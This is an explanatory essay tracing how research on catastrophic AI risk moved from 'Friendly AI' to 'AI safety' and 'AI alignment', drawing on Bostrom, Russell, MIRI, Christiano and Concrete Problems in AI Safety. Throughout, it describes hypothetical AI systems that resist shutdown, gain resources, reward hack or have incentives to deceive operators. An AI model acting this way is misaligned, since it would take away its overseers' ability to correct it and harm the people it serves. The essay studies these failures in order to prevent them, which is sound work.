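# From "AI safety" to "AI alignment": how research on catastrophic AI risk changed its name

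## Catastrophic risk, reliability and ethics as three kinds of research

"AI safety" and "AI alignment" are the two commonest names for research that aims to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Many people use them interchangeably. For one group of researchers, though, both names have stood for work on a particular danger: that a very capable AI system might kill or disempower humanity. Since 2001 members of that group have also called their subject Friendly AI, AGI safety and existential safety. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks.)

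The usual explanation for the renaming is that researchers studying catastrophic AI risk wanted to distinguish their subject from reliability research and AI ethics. Reliability research tries to make present AI systems do their jobs without accidents. AI ethics deals with fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of AI.

### Three problems

In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software after four crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian (Fortune, 2024). The system relies on cameras alone, so Tesla had added software to detect when poor visibility impaired the cameras and warn the driver. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, this software either failed to detect the problem or warned the driver only just before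 impact, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). By March 2026 the agency had counted nine crashes and one death, and it moved the case to a more detailed engineering analysis.

Everyone in this case agrees on what the car should do. The car can't always do it, and the people responsible learn from its failures. Tesla began work on an update the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. It concluded from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

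Suppose a company that has mostly hired men trains a model to rank job applicants, using its own past hiring decisions as the examples. The model learns to mark down applications that mention a women's college or a women's football team. It may be working correctly, in that it accurately predicts whom the company would have hired. But the past decisions were unfair, and the applicants it harms had no say in the matter. Critch and Krueger (2020) noted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that people often do not count many ethics problems of this sort as AI safety, because they pose no direct risk to anyone's body or property. Andrew Critch was then at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and David Krueger was a machine-learning researcher at the Université de Montréal. Both favoured a name of their own for the third kind of work.

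The third kind is harder to illustrate because its standard example is a thought experiment. It comes from Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Burden and colleagues (2023) retell it in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. An extremely capable system has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It works out that it could make more by turning the Earth, including its inhabitants, into a paperclip factory. It also predicts that its overseers would switch it off if they saw this coming, which would mean fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to stop them. Changing the instruction does not obviously help. If the system is told to make one million paperclips and then shut down, it can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to keep counting with ever more machinery.

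The paperclips are only an example, because almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist correction. As Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, puts it, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Even a machine with a very simple errand does better at it if nobody turns it off halfway through.

To address this problem, Nate Soares and his co-authors tried to work out how much value a machine should place on letting people press its off switch. Soares was a researcher at, and later director of, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, an early centre of this research that the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name. Burden and colleagues summarise the result. If the value is too low, the machine resists shutdown. If it is too high, the machine has a reason to provoke its overseers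 into pressing the switch. If the designers balance the two exactly, the machine has a reason to take large gambles and force a shutdown whenever they turn out badly. None of these settings makes the machine "corrigible", the term researchers use for a system that its overseers can readily correct.

### Why the third problem looked different in kind

Part of the answer lies in what happens as systems improve. Better cameras and software make the car safer, but improving a system that has the wrong goal can make it less safe. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a simple mechanism for this. Suppose a system plans with two learned parts, one that predicts what each action will lead to and one that scores the predicted results. If the system makes mistakes because its predictions are poor, better predictions fix them. But if the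 scoring is skewed, this ordinary engineering remedy does nothing or does harm, because better predictions make the system more effective at bringing about the wrong result.

A hiring model that more accurately reproduces unfair past decisions will discriminate more consistently, so greater competence makes this problem worse too. But the company can withdraw the model at any time, because the model has no plan that withdrawal would disrupt and no means of resisting it.

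In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car and a fatal crash are both personal losses, but only the crash is final. A global recession, or even a world war fought with conventional weapons, affects everyone but leaves humanity able to rebuild. He reserved the term "existential risk" for dangers that are both global and final, those that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Catastrophic risk is a broader term that covers any harm on a very large scale, recoverable or not.

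Bostrom argued for treating existential risks separately because people can't learn to handle them by repeated trial and error, as they have with car accidents, epidemics and reactor failures. Tesla uses trial and error when a crash leads to a report and then an update. That is reasonable for cars, even though the update comes too late for the first victims, but it doesn't work for an accident that leaves nobody able to make corrections. Bengio and colleagues (2025) have this kind of accident in mind in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* when they warn of a potentially irreversible loss of human control.

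Many people have found the argument unpersuasive. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, records two early doubts. The reviewer Brian Clegg thought Bostrom had not taken seriously enough the option of cutting the power, if necessary at the power station. Kevin Kelly expected people to reprogram any AI whose decisions they disliked, as they do with other software. Both assume that the system will not resist, which is the point in dispute, so their objections don't settle much.

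Ben Garfinkel's objection is better, I think most readers would agree, because it attacks the picture of a brilliant machine with a foolish goal.

He argues that understanding what its operator means is part of an AI's intelligence, so capability and good behaviour are more closely linked than the thought experiments suggest. And if progress is gradual, developers will see moderately capable systems misbehave and can correct later designs. Burden and colleagues grant much of this but doubt that it is enough, since aligning AI has proved harder than making it capable. Estimates of the danger still vary widely. In *Don't worry about superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar calls the bad outcomes very improbable and warns against letting fear of them delay the benefits of AI. In *The Problem*, MIRI argues that human extinction is the default outcome unless governments halt development.

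Agar doesn't expect an irreversible accident, but he can still accept that one would differ in kind from a car crash. The case for a distinct category is therefore stronger than the case for any particular estimate of the risk. But whether the category deserves its own researchers, money and name depends on the estimate.

### Motives and competence

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, used the example of a human assistant to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. The assistant believes that the boss likes apples and goes out to buy some, but the boss prefers oranges. The assistant was trying to do what the boss wanted, and knowing more would have prevented the mistake, but it would not help if the assistant were working for somebody else. Christiano wanted "alignment" to describe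 only the assistant's motives, though others defined the word more broadly.

Christiano admitted that it was unclear what "motive" could mean for software, and that an AI's motive cannot simply be inferred from the objective its developers used in training. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but few people try to have as many descendants as possible.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that makes the distinction concrete without any claim about an inner life. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran and dodged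 skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Its skill carried over to the new levels, but the goal it had learned was evidently something like "go right".

The researchers also turned this into a definition, which compares two explanations of the path τ that the agent follows in the new setting. An agent pursuing some reward would produce the path with probability p_agt(τ), and a device with no goal would produce it with probability p_dev(τ). "Goal misgeneralization" occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and yet, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), meaning that its behavior is better explained by a goal than by the lack of one. An agent that gets stuck or runs into an enemy shows a failure of competence instead.

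Unlike the paperclip maker, which received a bad instruction, the coin agent learned the wrong goal even though its reward was correct. It earned the reward if and only if it reached the coin. Bengio and colleagues treat bad instructions and wrongly learned goals as separate causes of misalignment that can operate at the same time.

In the video game, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but the researchers knew what to vary. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) had found examples of goal misgeneralization only in demonstrations, and none in systems in actual use. It also argues that in practice a wrong goal often makes a system perform badly. A model that learns to call a tumour malignant because the photograph contains a ruler will do badly on other photographs, so nobody is likely to deploy it. That is a good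 reason to expect developers to catch crude cases, but a weaker reason to expect them to catch a wrong goal in a system that performs well in every test they think to run.

Of the three problems at the start, the car in fog is a failure of competence and the paperclip maker is a failure of motive. The hiring model doesn't fit either description well, because it competently does what its makers trained it to do, and the objection is to what they trained it to do.

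### Two principal-agent problems

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* makes the other distinction, which is about who is supposed to serve whom. The idea comes from economics, and a 2014 summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) explains it with a house purchase. A buyer (the "principal") has no time to view houses and hires someone (the "agent") to do it. The agent wants the fee, will never have to live in the house, and, unlike the buyer, knows how many houses he really looked at.

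Bostrom describes two principal-agent problems in any project to build a very capable AI. The first is between the project's sponsors, perhaps a government or wealthy investors, and the developers they hire. This problem may be difficult, but it is familiar, and institutions have partial remedies, such as oversight boards or paying managers in company shares. The second, which Bostrom calls the control problem, is between the developers and the AI. The developers cannot rely on watching how the AI behaves, since a capable system with the wrong goal may behave well for as long as that serves that goal. He also argues that they must have safeguards in place before the system outmatches them, because afterwards it may be too late.

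Solving one of these problems does not solve the other. Developers might build an AI that does exactly what they want and then use it against their sponsors, or against everybody else. A name for the research that refers only to the second problem leaves this case out, even though the result could be just as permanent. Neither problem covers the rejected job applicant, who is not a principal because she neither commissioned the model nor built it. The model could serve its owner and developers perfectly while treating her unfairly.

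### What people do with a field's name

The names matter because people act on them. Christiano had no strong view on whether his problem should be called "alignment", but he thought it needed its own term to distinguish it from problems such as understanding what humans want.

The name used in grants, conferences, job advertisements and university courses helps determine, over a few years, who works in the field. Suppose a foundation offers grants for "AI safety". The engineer who works on cameras in fog can apply, and so can a theorist who works on off switches for machines that do not exist yet, although only the engineer has crash figures to show the committee. It is unclear whether the fairness researcher is eligible, and she may not think to apply. If the foundation renames the programme "existential safety", the camera engineer probably drops out, and a lawyer drafting a treaty on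 AI development comes in. If it chooses "alignment", the theorist stays, but the lawyer has to explain how a treaty fits the programme.

Outsiders take their expectations from the name too. Part of Rob Bensinger's job in communications at MIRI was to find words that outsiders would understand correctly, which was not easy. Critch and Krueger gave several reasons why technical researchers had written so little about existential risk from AI. One was that the idea first became popular as science fiction, and sensational press coverage put some academics off. Another was that most of the relevant work also bears on smaller problems of safety and ethics, so researchers tend to explain it by those more concrete uses. This gains them a hearing, but their readers may never learn which danger worries them most.

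A narrow name also has drawbacks, because the three kinds of work overlap. Critch and Krueger expected some methods for making cars safe to carry over to far more capable systems. They feared that other methods would work on cars and give people a false sense of security before failing on those systems. They also thought that questions of fairness and accountability could become questions of survival once AI had enough influence over how the world is run. People later disputed whether the three kinds of work could be separated at all.

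## 2001–2015: From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

"Friendly AI" is the oldest name for research on the danger from very capable machines. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) explained it at book length when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute. Its subject was how to get "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" from AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. This includes any machine that plans at least as well as a person, but not a spam filter, which makes no plans. Yudkowsky thought AI might pass the human level very quickly, and that the future of humanity depended on the result.

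### Good behaviour or good values

Yudkowsky meant the name to describe a machine's behaviour, not its inner workings. A Friendly AI would have to behave in ways that a person would roughly call friendly, but it would not need a copy of the human instinct for friendship. What counted as friendly would depend on its job, which might be controlling a city's traffic or all the matter in a solar system.

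Much of the book is nevertheless about goals, as its subtitle, "The Analysis and Design of Benevolent Goal Architectures", suggests. If programmers give an AI a fixed definition of good behaviour and later find a mistake in it, the AI has a reason to resist the correction, since the corrected version is worse by the original definition. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be uncertain about what Friendliness is and to treat its programmers' statements as evidence about it. Such an AI could accept a correction to its goals as readily as a correction to its factual beliefs.

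Yudkowsky also argued that Friendly AI could not depend on keeping the machine stupid or feeding it false information, because such methods might work for a while but would fail utterly in the long run. He thought it imprudent to assume that anyone could restrain an advanced AI by force. The book does include a safeguard called "controlled ascent", which tells an AI to slow down or consult its programmers if its self-improvement suddenly accelerates. In a very young AI this might be an automatic stop, but Yudkowsky classed it as an ethical rule for the AI to follow.

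The name "Friendly AI" suggested a machine that wishes people well, which made the problem sound as if it were only about giving AI the right values. Rob Bensinger said years later that MIRI had always meant the phrase to cover the whole technical problem of making powerful AI safe and possible to aim.

MIRI's own work had encouraged outsiders to see Friendly AI as a branch of applied moral philosophy. For years Yudkowsky's favoured solution was "coherent extrapolated volition", a very ambitious proposal about values. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and then combine the answers fairly. Bensinger recalled that many of the technical and philosophical problems had seemed specific to this proposal.

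### The autumn of 2014

According to Bensinger, Stuart Russell and MIRI were both looking for a replacement for "the Friendly AI problem" in 2014, when people were starting to take the field seriously. Neither liked "the control problem", the name Bostrom used in *Superintelligence*. In conversation Russell proposed "the alignment problem", MIRI liked it, and both began using it publicly.

This account is a recollection, partly second-hand, that Bensinger wrote after a brief talk with Yudkowsky. He showed it to Soares, who replied after a quick look that it didn't quite match his memory or divide the subject as he would, but was perhaps better than nothing. Bensinger passed this on and advised readers to treat the account with some skepticism. Soares didn't say which part seemed wrong, but his doubt deserves some weight because he was one of the two people writing MIRI's research agenda that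 autumn.

The drafts of that agenda are firmer evidence. On 23 October the draft still used "Friendly AI". By 20 November it used "aligned AI".

Between those dates a public argument about the danger broke out on Edge, a website where scientists and writers comment on one another's essays. On 14 November, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier responded to recent warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), complaining that talk of machines taking over brought religious thinking into what ought to be a technical field. MIRI (2014) was discussing the exchange by 18 November. Russell replied to Lanier later than most of the others, but still in November, and used the phrase "the value alignment problem".

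Russell argued that the danger comes from machines that are very good at making decisions but have a slightly wrong objective, not from machines becoming conscious or malicious. In his mathematical version, a system chooses values for *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* < *n*. Because the objective doesn't constrain the other variables, the system will often push them to extremes. For example, if a company asks a system to heat an office as cheaply as possible while keeping every room at 20 degrees, the cheapest solution may be to seal the vents. The objective includes cost and temperature but not fresh air, so *n* is 3 and *k* is 2.

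Russell argued that a sufficiently capable system, like the paperclip maker, has reason to stay in operation and acquire resources. He wanted the field to change its aim from intelligence as such to intelligence "provably aligned with human values", but he did not ask for regulation of basic research.

The drafts and the reply are consistent with Bensinger's story but don't prove it. MIRI's wording changed, and "Friendly AI" disappeared from its agenda, within the same four weeks in which Russell's reply appeared. MIRI's staff could have taken the word from a conversation, from the reply, or from both.

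Russell's reply also suggests that he did not choose "alignment" to separate catastrophic risk from more ordinary problems. He wrote that researchers would have to solve value alignment even for relatively unintelligent systems that work among people, and he made the same point in slides published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. A household robot, for example, needs some grasp of what its owners care about long before any robot could threaten humanity. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) says that the earliest uses of the term concerned highly advanced AI. That is true of MIRI's use, but Russell also had less intelligent systems in mind.

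### An earlier "value alignment"

Shapiro and Shachter (2002) had put the two words together twelve years before Russell, in *User-agent value alignment*. They began from the principal-agent problem, which Bostrom would later apply to the makers of a very capable AI. Their principal was an ordinary user, and their agent was a piece of technology that could perceive and do only a limited number of things. The user and the agent might describe the task in different terms. Shapiro and Shachter identified conditions that must hold before the user can trust such an agent, and proved that it is always possible to create those conditions.

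This is essentially the problem that Russell described in 2014, without the threat to humanity. The paper appeared in AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents*, the proceedings of a symposium where other contributors discussed a driving aid and safe learning in monkeys. So in its first known use, "value alignment" was a topic within safety research, and nobody there seems to have thought of "alignment" as an alternative to "safety".

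Few later researchers cited the paper. Russell may have read it, heard the phrase from someone who had, or come up with it independently, and no evidence found so far shows which. The phrase is a fairly natural one for someone who wants a machine's values to match a person's.

### The December agenda

MIRI announced the finished document on 23 December 2014, in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Benja Fallenstein, both at MIRI, called a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals".

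The agenda divided the work into three challenges. Developers would have to build a system that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, specify beneficial goals, and make sure the system helps its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes. Only the second challenge is about values in the ordinary sense, and it accounts for one of the agenda's six research topics.

Most of the agenda concerned the first. The agenda gave the example of making as much diamond as possible, a goal that poses no moral difficulty. The programmers can define diamond exactly, as a certain arrangement of atoms. But the machine learns and revises its own model of the world, and somebody has to specify what in that model counts as diamond. If the machine discovers quantum physics, its new model may contain nothing that matches the atoms in the definition, so the machine may not pursue the goal even though it is clear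 and harmless.

Soares and Fallenstein took another example from a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary search program was meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Instead, the program arrived at a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. A simulation limited to the parts that seemed relevant would not have revealed this solution. They concluded that testing alone would not be enough for a far more intelligent system, and that developers would also need a theory of why it should work.

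The agenda separates its subject from other research, though it makes little use of the word "aligned" to do so. Soares and Fallenstein left out program verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software meets its specification. They called it absolutely crucial for extremely reliable programs, but left it out because many people were already working on it and they wanted problems that ordinary AI research would neglect. They also used the word "safe", writing that intelligent systems must be open to correction if they are to be safe.

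The trouble with "Friendly AI" was that people thought it meant kindness. The term was never likely to be confused with road safety, so the usual explanation for "alignment" is wrong about this first step, at least at MIRI. The institute did, however, want to direct people towards neglected work on very capable machines.

### Two meanings from the start

Russell and MIRI now both used the word "alignment", but for somewhat different problems. For Russell, value alignment meant giving a machine the right objective, and enough doubt about that objective that it would defer to people. In 2016, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, formulated this as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, but at first only the human knows what that is. The approach relies heavily on the robot's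 uncertainty, because it means the robot does better if it watches the human and learns.

Bensinger recalled that MIRI had a broader aim, which was for researchers to find any technical means of getting good results from powerful AI, including limits on what the AI can do. One of his later examples is an AI that is superhumanly good at nanotechnology but too socially inept to think of deceiving its operators. This AI behaves well because it lacks a particular ability, not because anyone has improved its values, and Bensinger counts designing it this way as a central case of alignment research.

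MIRI came to illustrate its version of the problem by asking how one could use an AI to produce two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, without causing anything strange or disruptive along the way. MIRI liked the example because hardly anyone has strong moral views about duplicate strawberries, which leaves only the question of whether people can direct a powerful machine toward a goal and get only that result.

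Bensinger traced this difference back to 2001, arguing that Friendliness had always meant good behaviour, however achieved. The book partly supports him. Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI by outward behaviour and meant the term to cover many design methods. But he also excluded solutions that rely on limited intelligence, and the socially inept nanotechnologist is at least very similar to those. MIRI's subject had grown wider since 2001, even if its members remembered it as always having been wide.

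The December agenda is mixed evidence too. Its definition refers to goals, and Russell could have accepted it without much trouble. Soares and Fallenstein even called his favoured technique, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do, a good start on the problem of values. They differed from him in also including research on containing an AI and on designing one that has little effect on the world, neither of which requires it to have good values. The two definitions gave readers that winter little reason to expect a quarrel. By July 2016 MIRI was using "aligned" to mean aligned with the interests of the operators.

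The wider meaning also explains why MIRI dropped the word "value". If value is one part of the problem, "value alignment" is a poor name for the whole, and it invites the same misunderstanding as "Friendly AI". Bensinger remembered wanting a word with as little content as possible. In *AI alignment*, an article on the reference website Arbital, Yudkowsky (2015) used "AI alignment" for the field and reserved "value alignment problem" for what he called Russell's "primary subproblem", matching an AI's preferences to human ones.

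He was not very thorough about it. Another listing of Arbital's *AI alignment* pages has an entry for researchers in "value alignment theory", and Arbital describes Yudkowsky as cofounder of that field with Bostrom. The longer phrase evidently stayed on the site for some time after MIRI wrote its agenda without it.

### "Bridge safety"

The Arbital article states the broad meaning most plainly, defining AI alignment as the study of how to develop sufficiently advanced machines "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". Yudkowsky even included the debate over how quickly an AI might gain in ability. Christiano objected to this breadth in 2018. The word "alignment" was supposed to suggest pointing a rocket, which you still have to do after you have built it.

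He used the rocket to explain his objection to "control problem", which sounds as if the rocket is already heading the wrong way and the crew must wrestle it back. He thought "AI safety" made good results sound like something developers add to an AI after building it. Engineers, he pointed out, have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for making bridges that don't fall down. Standing up is part of what a bridge is for, and he thought producing good results should likewise be part of what it means to build an advanced AI.

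Russell had made much the same comparison in November 2014, when he wrote that alignment is an intrinsic part of AI, just as containment is an intrinsic part of nuclear fusion research. Neither man complained that "AI safety" had attracted the wrong people, and Yudkowsky did not mention here any worry about confusion with self-driving cars or unfair hiring software.

The argument is not very accurate about bridge building. Structural engineers have a good deal of safety theory, and have had an academic journal called *Structural Safety* since 1982. They use safety factors, which are ratios of the load at which a structure would fail to the load they expect. If an engineer expects a beam to carry 100 tonnes and designs it to fail only at 200, its safety factor is 2. Building codes set minimum standards, and inspectors who had no part in the design check the finished bridge.

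Bridges need inspectors even if their designers consider safety an intrinsic part of the job. In 1967 the Silver Bridge, between West Virginia and Ohio, collapsed and killed 46 people after a single link in its suspension chain broke. The United States then introduced national standards for inspecting bridges.

Yudkowsky could reply that some of this supports him. A safety factor is part of the calculations from the beginning, and the engineer who sizes the beam applies it. Inspection is useful only if someone has already designed the bridge to carry its load. An AI company that trained the most capable system it could and only then brought in the safety team would be making the mistake he describes. Designing for safety from the start is good advice for building AI, but it does not follow that safety needs no theory or specialists of its own, or that "AI safety" is a bad name for their work.

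Soares and Fallenstein had already pointed out a bigger difference between bridges and AI in the December agenda. Nobody can build a useful bridge without knowing how to keep it up, but they thought that people might well learn to build extremely intelligent machines before learning to align them, and that competing teams would then be tempted to cut corners. They deliberately chose research that would help with aligned systems in particular rather than with intelligent systems in general. They treated building intelligent machines and aligning them as separable in practice, which is why the field needed to exist. Yudkowsky was saying that the two *ought* not to be separate. If that is a reason to do without the name "AI safety", it is also a reason to do without "AI alignment", since engineers have no separate theory of bridge alignment either.

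Some people have since drawn the opposite lesson from engineering. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a growing tendency to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, a trend it considers unfortunate.

It is uncertain when Yudkowsky first made the bridge argument. He began the Arbital article on 26 March 2015, but the available text dates from 27 January 2017, and he could have added the passage at any time in between. The title may also be later than the article. Jha and colleagues date the phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016, and other parts of Arbital use the older label "value alignment", which was plausibly the article's original subject. If the passage dates from March 2015, MIRI had an objection to "AI safety" within a few months of giving up "Friendly AI". If it dates from late 2016, Yudkowsky wrote it after researchers at the large AI companies had begun to use "AI safety"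 for accidents in ordinary machine learning.

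## 2015–2016: "AI safety" widens to cover ordinary machine learning

At the start of 2015, "AI safety" could still mean work on the danger from superintelligent machines and little else. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University used it that way on 11 January, when it announced a new open letter. Its announcement, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), divided the signers into "AI scientists and AI safety researchers". The safety researchers it named were Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI. Russell shared their concern, but the centre listed him among the scientists.

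Eighteen months later, researchers at Google were using the same two words for a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase.

### "Robust and beneficial"

The letter came out of a private conference organised by the Future of Life Institute in Puerto Rico. According to *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015), the institute funded the conference with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of CSER. *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015) called the meeting an "AI safety conference", but the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), doesn't use the word "safety". It asks instead for research to keep increasingly capable AI "robust and beneficial", and explains this as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

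Few people who build AI could object to that. The signers came to include Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and soon became a prominent sceptic about superintelligence. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Soares and Christiano also signed. A signature is therefore weak evidence that the signer worried about extinction.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) drafted a longer document of the same name to go with the letter, and divided it into "short-term" and "long-term" priorities. The short-term half covers unemployment, legal liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, then computer science research under four headings: verification, validity, security and control. The long-term half applies the same four headings to systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell and his co-authors argued that a modest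 investment makes sense if the probability of such systems is more than negligible, as with insuring a house against fire, but they didn't try to show that such systems were likely.

The two halves are closely related, as the problem of validity shows. A proof that a system works has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the system can do harm because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. The short-term half illustrates a wrong ψ with a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. The long-term half describes a very capable system that takes control of its own reward signal, which is much the same failure in a more dangerous machine. The long-term half also discusses "aligning" an AI's values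 with ours, with the word still in quotation marks.

The broad phrase brought in money and respectability. The institute used it again that year in a call for research proposals, the first part of a $10 million programme that Elon Musk funded. The institute planned to award about $6 million through the call, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. In December the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, reprinted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) in its magazine. By then nearly 7,000 people had signed the open letter, many of them AAAI Fellows.

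### Accidents of any size

The letter made the subject acceptable but gave machine-learning researchers little to work on. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) tried to supply practical research problems. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah were then at Google Brain and later helped to found the AI company Anthropic. Their four co-authors, who included Christiano, came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

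Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, which they defined as cases where a designer had a task in mind, but the system built for it was badly designed and did something harmful that nobody intended. The definition covers harm of any size, from a broken vase to human extinction caused by an AI built to make paperclips. But they thought that discussing extreme scenarios could become needlessly speculative, and that researchers would usually get further by studying practical problems in current machine learning.

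"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. Two of them arise because the designer has given the robot the wrong objective. The robot may cause side effects, such as knocking over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. It may also "reward hack", which means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess could disable its vision instead of cleaning.

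"Scalable oversight" is about an objective that is right but takes too much time or effort to check often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, but having it ask a person about every object it picks up would be impractical.

The last two problems can arise even when the objective is right, because the robot is still learning or has learned from the wrong data. "Safe exploration" means trying new methods without causing a disaster. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical socket. "Robustness to distributional shift" means coping with situations unlike those in training. A robot trained in a factory may use chemicals that are far too harsh for an office and be completely confident that they are suitable.

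Amodei and colleagues listed privacy, fairness, security and deliberate misuse as related topics outside their own. The hiring model that marks down women would presumably have belonged under fairness. They praised work on those topics, so they were widening "AI safety" to include unreliable machines without claiming that it covered everything wrong with AI. The boundary was not very firm, though. In an interview that August, Amodei gave an example of distributional shift that was also a fairness problem. Google's photo software had labelled black people as gorillas, which he put down partly to training data that consisted largely of pictures of white people.

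### The same problems under another name

A month after *Concrete Problems*, MIRI published its own machine learning agenda, with "alignment" rather than "safety" in the title. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues listed eight research areas. Four of them each closely resemble one of the five accident problems in *Concrete Problems*.

| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, June 2016 | Closest area in MIRI's agenda, July 2016 |
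|---|---|
| Side effects | Impact measures: penalising large effects that the task doesn't need |
| Reward hacking | Environmental goals: pursuing a result in the world instead of a sensor reading |
| Scalable oversight | Informed oversight: helping a person judge what the system has done |
| Distributional shift | Ambiguity identification: noticing that the training data leave the answer open, and asking |
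| Safe exploration | No area of its own |
| No problem of its own | Imitating people faithfully; avoiding freak examples of a concept; stopping once the goal is well enough achieved; removing incentives to deceive operators or compete for resources |

Taylor and colleagues wrote that ambiguity identification and distributional shift are the same technical challenge. They credited Christiano and, to a lesser extent, Amodei and Olah with seeding many of their ideas. They considered both agendas valuable, and referred readers to the 2015 priorities document for a wider survey of near-term and long-term "AI safety". So MIRI, too, was now using "AI safety" as the broader name, and we can learn little about which problems researchers had in mind from whether they put "safety" or "alignment" in a title. The researchers did differ in what they would accept as a solution, as their work on side effects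 shows.

Suppose the cleaning robot earns 10 points for moving a box across a room and loses a point for the time it takes to go around a vase. It scores 10 by going through the vase and 9 by going around, so it breaks the vase. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but nobody can list everything else in a room that the robot could break.

Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the environment. The simplest version measures the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the room's present state, *s*ᵢ, and its starting state, *s*₀. If a broken vase adds 2 to that distance, the destructive route is worth only 8 and the robot goes around. But the penalty also gives the robot a reason to prevent every other change, so if a colleague came in and moved a chair, the robot would have a reason to move it back.

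A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, so the robot is no longer blamed for the chair. But standing still can be harmful, for instance when the robot is halfway through carrying something heavy. The designers might instead use a cautious routine that is known to be safe as the baseline. They would still have to decide what counts as a change, since a spinning fan is either constantly changing or not changing at all, depending on how the software describes it.

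They also considered penalising the robot's empowerment, which measures, in bits, how precisely an agent's actions can control what happens next. But a button that cuts off the electricity to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not. The penalty might also lead a robot to smash a vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

Amodei and colleagues knew that none of these ideas was a solution, and they proposed an experiment. Researchers would build a simple simulated room, give the agent a block to move, and scatter vases in a new random arrangement each time. They would then see whether an agent with a general penalty learned to avoid the vases without any instruction about them. If it did, they could try real environments and eventually quite different tasks.

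MIRI's example is an AI that builds a house for a homeless family. The AI shouldn't tear down the neighbours' houses for materials, but a good house also has large effects that everyone wants, by improving the lives of the people who live in it.

Taylor and colleagues started from a proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein that resembles the standing-still comparison. The AI predicts a few important features of the world, *V*, under its plan π and under a "null" plan ∅ in which it does nothing special. The impact of π is the distance between the two probability distributions over *V*. This measure penalises demolishing the neighbours' houses but also improving the occupant's life, so the AI can get a better score by building the house and then keeping the occupant out.

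To fix this, they suggested that the AI might penalise only effects that don't follow from achieving its goal. The occupant's new life follows from the completion of the house, but the neighbours' loss doesn't, so the AI would penalise only the loss. They pointed out that this rule isn't quite right either. If the house is badly designed and later collapses, the collapse also follows from its completion, while the money spent on bricks doesn't, so the AI would penalise the spending but not the collapse. The AI would have to ask its operators about some effects.

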